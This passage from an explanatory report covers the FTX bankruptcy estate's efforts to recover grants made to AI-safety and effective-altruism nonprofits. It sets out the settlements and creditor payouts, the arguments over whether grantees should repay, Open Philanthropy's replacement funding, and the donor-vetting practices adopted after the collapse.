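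Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds much AI safety work, supplied the $1.7 million together with the parent organisation of his grant programme, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. They treated most of it as an advance on future donations. Whenever the programme recommends a donation to Lightcone, Tallinn will pay only half, until he has withheld $1.29 million. Lightcone will therefore bear about three quarters of the settlement by receiving smaller donations over several years.

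### The Center for AI Safety

On 25 October 2023 the estate asked the court for permission to subpoena the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), best known for its 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. FTX had sent CAIS at least $6.5 million in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The payments ran from May to September, so some may have fallen within the 90 days before the bankruptcy.

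The estate was asking for documents and had not yet sued for the money. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) quoted the estate as saying that CAIS had refused to account for the payments voluntarily. A phone call in August and emails in early October had not settled the matter, and CAIS had not replied to a formal request on 10 October. This is the estate's account, and CAIS had not given its own when the article appeared.

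Neither side appears to have announced how the dispute ended. CAIS may have settled privately, or the estate may have let its November 2024 deadline for suing pass. The motion shows that CAIS resisted giving information, but not whether it had set any money aside or was willing to repay it.

### Did it pay to resist?

| Recipient | FTX money | Unspent | How it began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
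| ARC | $1.25 million | Most of it | ARC set the money aside in 2022 | Returned in 2024, less expenses |
| BERI | Not given in its notice | Not given | Settlement proceedings | Returned money; amount not given |
| Effective Ventures | $26.8 million in 2022 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Paid 100 percent of the 2022 money |
| GiveWell | $1.5 million, through an intermediary | None | The estate proposed terms | Paid $625,000 |
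| Lightcone and CFAR | $4.9 million, by the estate's count | Not disclosed | The estate sued | Settled for $1.7 million |
| CAIS | At least $6.5 million | Not disclosed | The estate sought a subpoena | None announced |

Lightcone paid a smaller share than ARC or Effective Ventures, so resistance may have saved it money. Including legal fees, the dispute cost Lightcone about 65 percent of its grants, and it took up most of Habryka's energy for a year. GiveWell paid about 42 percent of its grant in a settlement that the estate had suggested, without a lawsuit. The comparison is imperfect because the estate was asking the New Ventures Fund for the other half. Still, an organisation could get terms well below full repayment without fighting.

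ARC could probably have asked for a discount too. It paid in full because it thought the money belonged to someone else, and it could afford to because it still had most of the grant.

In July 2025 the estate agreed to drop six lawsuits against political organisations over donations of about $28.75 million (Wittenberg, 2025, *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11*). Dismissal often follows a settlement, so the organisations may have paid something.

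### What creditors received

Grantees' repayments made little difference to the total, because the estate raised far more by selling FTX's assets. FTX bought shares in the AI company Anthropic for $500 million in 2021, and the estate sold them for about $1.3 billion in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026). That sale raised more than 18 times as much as the 50 or so nonprofits returned. The estate also recovered over $400 million from Modulo Capital, a hedge fund that Bankman-Fried had financed, according to a New York Times report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024).

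The estate began paying customers in February 2025. A customer representative quoted in Fortune said that the wait had led to suicides, depression and divorces (McGrath 2025). The estate paid out more than $5 billion in the second round that May, according to Octus' *FTX to Distribute More Than $5B in Second Distribution on May 30*, and about $1.6 billion in the third, which began in September. A fourth round of $2.2 billion followed in March 2026. It raised total payments to customers of FTX.com, the international exchange, to 96 percent of their claims, according to Bitcoinist's *Fourth Payout*.

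FTX (2026) announced a fifth round of payments, about $900 million, for 31 July. That round brought customers of both the international and the American exchange to 105 percent of their claims, Unchained reported. General unsecured creditors reached 103 percent, and people with the smallest claims reached 120 percent. These rates apply only to claims the estate has accepted. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) noted in October that some claims were still in dispute and that customers had to pass identity checks and meet other requirements before they could collect.

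The percentages also depend on what the estate counts as a customer's loss. The court valued each account in dollars at the prices of 11 November 2022, after the collapse of FTX had helped push the crypto market down. A customer who had kept $10,000 in cash on the exchange has received $10,500. The extra $500 works out to less than 1.4 percent a year over the 44 months between the bankruptcy and the fifth payment, which is well below inflation. A customer who had kept bitcoin did much worse, because they received only slightly more than their coins were worth at those low prices and missed the rise that followed. Elizabeth, the grantee who gave her leftover money to food banks, had this in mind when she argued that customers were still owed something.

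A separate case in 2026 measured the loss differently. The Block's *FTX's former law firm, auditor agree to pay $66 million* described a settlement in which the customers' lawyers proposed valuing lost crypto at 14 May prices and subtracting whatever each customer received from the bankruptcy. By that measure, many customers who had recovered 105 percent still had large losses, and $66 million would cover little of what they were owed.

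By August 2024, "lots of" creditors had already sold their claims to firms that specialize in distressed assets, according to Axios' *FTX, Alameda ordered to pay $12.7B to creditors* (2024). A customer who sold at 8 cents on the dollar, one of the early prices that grantees had worried about, would have received nothing more, while the buyer would by now have collected about 13 times what it paid.

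### Does repayment weaken the case for returning grants?

ARC's condition was nearly met. By May 2024 the estate expected customers to recover the full dollar value of their claims, but had not yet paid any of them. ARC returned its grant that year anyway, without explaining how it had applied the condition. The decision is easy to defend, because full recovery was still only a forecast in a reorganisation plan, and the forecast valued claims at 2022 prices.

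The recovery matters to anyone whose main reason for repaying was to relieve hardship. The $70 million from nonprofits was less than 1 percent of what creditors have received. A grant returned now would go mostly to people who have already recovered more than the dollar value of their claims, or to firms that bought those claims cheaply. FTX even scheduled a May 2026 payment to investors who held its preferred shares. Brad West's argument that a grantee could do more good with the money is stronger now than when customers seemed likely to lose most of their savings.

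The recovery does less to weaken the argument from ownership. FTX took the deposits without permission, and a rise in the value of Anthropic shares did not make that honest. An appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction in June 2026, even though most customers had by then recovered nearly all the dollar value of their claims. The recovery also cannot justify spending leftover money in December 2022. Nobody knew then that an AI boom would help cover the shortfall, so a grantee who spent the money was risking somebody else's savings.

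The estate's recovery supports waiting over either spending the money or rushing to return it. By the end of 2024, a grantee who had set money aside in 2022 could see that customers would recover the dollar value of their claims, that many bitcoin holders would still be worse off, and whether the estate had asked for the grant back.

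## Who helped the grantees, and what changed in checking donors?

Grantees who set money aside still had to pay rent and salaries, and others had never received their FTX money at all. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*, drawing on a Reuters report, mentioned a doctoral student at Cambridge who had to drop out because his funding never came. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) was the obvious place to ask for help because it was the largest remaining funder of AI safety, but its own assets were shrinking.

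### Open Philanthropy's offer

As FTX was failing, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, published a statement on its behalf. He said it had no money in FTX and still expected to spend billions of dollars on long-term risks over the coming decades. But it would pause most new commitments on advanced AI, pandemics and the growth of effective altruism for about a month, because many more projects would now be competing for its money and the stock market had fallen. Open Philanthropy's assets lost almost half their value during 2022, according to its annual review. Karnofsky made exceptions for existing commitments, urgent requests that looked very strong, and money that core grantees needed to avoid costly disruption. On 13 November he added that FTX had very likely committed "outrageous, unacceptable fraud".

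Open Philanthropy then invited applications from FTX grantees in the same fields. They could apply if the Future Fund had not paid everything it promised, or if the collapse had disrupted their funding in some other way, for example because they had expected a regrant. They could also apply if they had received money and wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors or depositors.

Open Philanthropy was least certain about people who wanted to set money aside. It did not yet know how it would treat their requests, and warned them not to assume that it would fund them or to presume what it would decide was right in their case. It was also unsure whether they could legally return the money. It would hold every applicant to its usual standard, with some allowance for stability and continuity, and expected to turn some down, possibly a sizeable fraction. A grantee deciding that month whether to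 freeze a grant therefore could not count on a replacement.

One reader asked whether Open Philanthropy would guarantee to cover clawbacks, which might calm many people at little cost. A staff member did not expect to offer this, but encouraged anyone worried to apply. Another commenter said a guarantee from a rich funder could backfire by making the estate more likely to sue grantees, just as someone with a broken leg is more likely to sue a penniless philosophy student if the student is insured.

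The same commenter was more interested in people who might come to feel morally obliged to repay money they could legally keep. A funder could match whatever such a grantee repaid out of their own pocket. A grantee who put in $5,000 would then send back $10,000, and no grantee could repay using only the funder's money.

The pause ended around the turn of the year, once Open Philanthropy had decided how much stricter to be with applicants, including FTX grantees. Staff ranked nearly all the long-term-risk grants it had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders, and sorted them into tiers. They then compared the cost of funding each tier with what Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its capital had to last 20 to 50 years. They decided to fund grants in the top four tiers, and those in the fifth under some conditions. About 40 percent of Open Philanthropy's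 own recent grantmaking, by dollar value, would have passed the stricter test, and about 70 percent the looser one. Karnofsky's best guess was 55 percent.

### What it paid

Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees change careers. A reader of Karnofsky's statement had suggested something similar, three-month exit grants for people whose projects did not merit longer support. The $753,162 excludes grants to organisations, which Open Philanthropy listed separately without a combined total. Five months after the call, someone asked on the forum how much the programme had paid and apparently got no reply.

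The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is the clearest case of a replacement. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* records a grant of $1.25 million over two years. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Open Philanthropy's main donors. The grant is exactly the size of ARC's FTX grant, which other supporters had been happy to replace. The grant record does not mention FTX, but it seems unlikely that the amounts match by coincidence.

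Other grants are harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* lists $5.16 million for CAIS in November 2022, less than the $6.5 million or more that CAIS had received from FTX. Open Philanthropy may have been planning that grant before FTX collapsed. It also gave Effective Ventures $11.4 million for general support. It is unclear whether any of that money went toward Effective Ventures' settlement with the FTX estate, and the full amount would have covered less than half of the settlement.

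Open Philanthropy also tried to bring in other donors. It said people considering six-figure gifts could contribute to its effort or ask to see particular kinds of applications, which it would share with the applicants' permission.

### Should large funders have repaid the victims?

Some people on the forum thought the debate about repayment had put the burden on the wrong people. A researcher who had to give up $30,000 could lose their home, while Open Philanthropy recommended more than $650 million in grants in 2022. A large funder could also make one payment to the estate, sparing hundreds of people the cost of a lawyer. A lump sum was perhaps the only practical way for money from gifts too small for the estate to pursue to reach customers.

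Another reason was that organisations that never took FTX money may also have gained from it. When FTX paid for an AI safety project, other funders could spend their money elsewhere, which may have weakened competition for their grants. One commenter proposed working out who was better off because of FTX and treating that gain as a debt, which funders could then choose to take on.

This would also stop fraud from enriching the causes it was meant to serve, which was Elizabeth's concern about her leftover money. If a funder takes $1 million from its AI safety budget and gives it to FTX's customers, AI safety has $1 million less, even if every grantee keeps their grant. The same thing happens when a grantee returns $1 million and a funder replaces it. The customers get their money and the project continues, but the funder has $1 million less for whoever it would have supported next.

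The main difficulty is the person next in line for the money. After Open Philanthropy raised its standards, that might be a researcher who had never dealt with FTX and whose project would have won a grant a year earlier. If the money came from a global health budget, a family might go without a bed net. One forum member argued that such people had even less to do with FTX than its depositors did, and should not bear the loss unless morality clearly required it. Donors to global health could also fairly ask why they should pay for a windfall that went mostly to work on the long-term future.

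A standing promise to repay would give grantees less reason to ask where money came from and give a bankruptcy estate more reason to sue them. Some supporters of repayment hoped it would rescue effective altruism's reputation. Others answered that returning every dollar might hardly change public opinion, and that people should help those they have harmed because it is right.

The argument is most convincing for projects that another funder would have supported anyway. FTX had saved that funder money, so the funder only gives up the saving by replacing the grant. ARC is a good example, since Open Philanthropy had already supported it in March 2022. It is much harder to see why Open Philanthropy should pay for a project it would never have chosen, just because Bankman-Fried's staff had chosen it. If the person running such a project faces hardship, that is a reason to help them, but a career-transition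 grant does that and costs less.

### What could anyone have known?

An ordinary grantee could have asked which company was paying and whether the promise was binding, but finding the fraud would have been much harder. FTX had audited accounts and well-known investors. Its auditors had not examined its internal controls, and the law did not require them to do so for a private company. Yudkowsky seems right that grantees could not have known about the fraud.

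Some of effective altruism's leaders had more information about Bankman-Fried. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* describes a dispute at Alameda in April 2018, a year before FTX began. Four executives confronted Bankman-Fried and offered to buy him out if he resigned. In a document written for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. He refused to resign, and they left, along with about half of the 30 employees.

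In the weeks before and months after the meeting, Tara Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and unscrupulous, according to four people who knew of the conversations. Mac Aulay had co-founded Alameda and previously run the Centre for Effective Altruism. People familiar with the discussions told TIME that the leaders had played down the concerns or treated them as a typical start-up quarrel. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions while an investigation was under way, and Karnofsky did not respond.

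Nobody who gave these warnings says they reported a specific crime or foresaw a fraud of this size. Prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019, after the dispute at Alameda. Another employee who quit in 2018 later wrote that Bankman-Fried had been a bad manager but had treated him fairly over his shares and had let him tell job candidates not to join. He agreed that the accounting had been poor, and thought he could have made a better prediction from it. He wanted charities to run the same checks on every donor, so that the checks would not depend on someone deciding that a warning was serious enough.

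Still, the leaders could have been more careful without predicting a fraud. The complaints were about accounts and honesty, and that was a good reason to ask for independent evidence before tying a movement to one man's fortune. Beckstead instead went to run the Future Fund, and MacAskill advised it. MacAskill replied "Very much so!" when Elon Musk asked him in 2022 whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried.

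### The two inquiries

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX and Alameda. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, wrote that his team reviewed tens of thousands of documents, interviewed dozens of witnesses, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew about the fraud. He added that three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, who had pleaded guilty, testified at the trial that only they and Bankman-Fried had known.

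That is good evidence on a narrow question. Outsiders can't judge from it whether leaders should have acted on the 2018 warnings, and Effective Ventures withheld the details to protect confidences and legal privilege. One former board member said she had resigned partly because leaders had ignored warning signs and then shown no interest in investigating.

In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024), Zachary Robinson, who ran the American charity, argued against a further, public inquiry. He thought that people with private information would have little reason to cooperate, and that an investigator who promised them anonymity could not then publish enough to persuade sceptics. He also pointed to the cost. Legal fees for Mintz's investigation and related work came to over $750,000, about as much as Open Philanthropy spent on career transitions for FTX grantees.

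The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened its own inquiry into the British charity in December 2022. *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the Commission's report, concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently after the collapse. They had ringfenced the FTX money they held, £3.3 million and $300,000, and excluded the two trustees with FTX roles from decisions about the bankruptcy. They also obtained a "defence against money laundering" from the National Crime Agency. People can seek this defence under British law if they suspect that property is criminal and that they might commit an offence by dealing with it. A British grantee who suspected that a grant was stolen may therefore have needed advice before sending it anywhere, even back to its owners.

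The Charity Commission was more critical of the years before. Until October 2022, new trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts of interest. One trustee was chief executive of FTX Foundation and another advised the Future Fund, so it was unclear which organisation they were acting for at any given time. The inquiry found no evidence of an unmanaged conflict over the FTX money or of a trustee working against the charity. It also found that the charity had not followed its financial policies or reviewed them regularly as its income grew.

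### New checks, and what they would have missed

Effective Ventures now checks the background of anyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000. It keeps a list of people whose money it will not take and gives more weight than before to judgments of character. When Robinson wrote, these checks had not led it to return any donation, but at least one of its projects had decided not to approach a donor.

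Robinson doubted that the checks would have exposed FTX. The screening tool relies mainly on legal investigations and published reports of misconduct, so it can miss a fraudster who hasn't been caught. He thought finding this fraud would have required at least a financial audit by experts. Character judgments might have been more likely to expose him, since the complaints about Bankman-Fried were circulating years before his arrest, but only if the people who had heard them told those deciding whether to take his money.

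Grantees can do more to limit the damage from a bad donor than to detect one. Even Effective Ventures, a large charity, took a long time to establish how much FTX money it had. It had to work out which of its two charities held the money, which FTX companies had sent it, how much had been spent and which promised transfers had never arrived. A grantee can record the payer's legal name and the date of each payment on the day it arrives, and track spending from the grant separately, which also prevents disputes about how much is unspent.

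In 2022, some Effective Ventures projects made a worse mistake by spending money that FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. This used up unrestricted funds that Effective Ventures had not committed to them. Robinson called this embarrassing and urged nonprofits to ask donors for money in advance. Effective Ventures has since set rules on when projects can spend and requires them to hold reserves.

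Reserves can look healthier from outside than they are. Effective Ventures (2023) said that its British charity did not rely on FTX money for its future operations. Robinson later said that Effective Ventures' two charities together had been in a financial crisis, because they had counted on millions more from FTX and faced claims over what they had already received. An organisation can run a simple test of its reserves by checking whether it could lose its largest donor's future grants, repay the unspent part of that donor's last grant, and still make payroll.

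Grantees who share a legal entity also need to agree in advance what happens if one project's donor fails. Effective Ventures had no clear process for a project that ran out of money, and a claim over one project's grant could affect all of its projects. This was one reason it decided to turn them into independent organisations. A small project that stays with a sponsor can still ask for a written agreement on who would pay the lawyers and whose reserves would cover a repayment.

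The hardest advice to follow is to avoid depending on one donor. Jack Lewars argued in *What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding* (2022) that having more funders would protect grantees from a single rejection or a sudden loss of money, and would make it harder for one donor's wealth to sway a movement's ideas. But a second funder offers less protection if it loses money at the same time as the first. Crypto and technology shares both fell in 2022, and FTX's grantees found that the main alternative to the Future Fund had lost almost half its assets and stopped taking on most new commitments.
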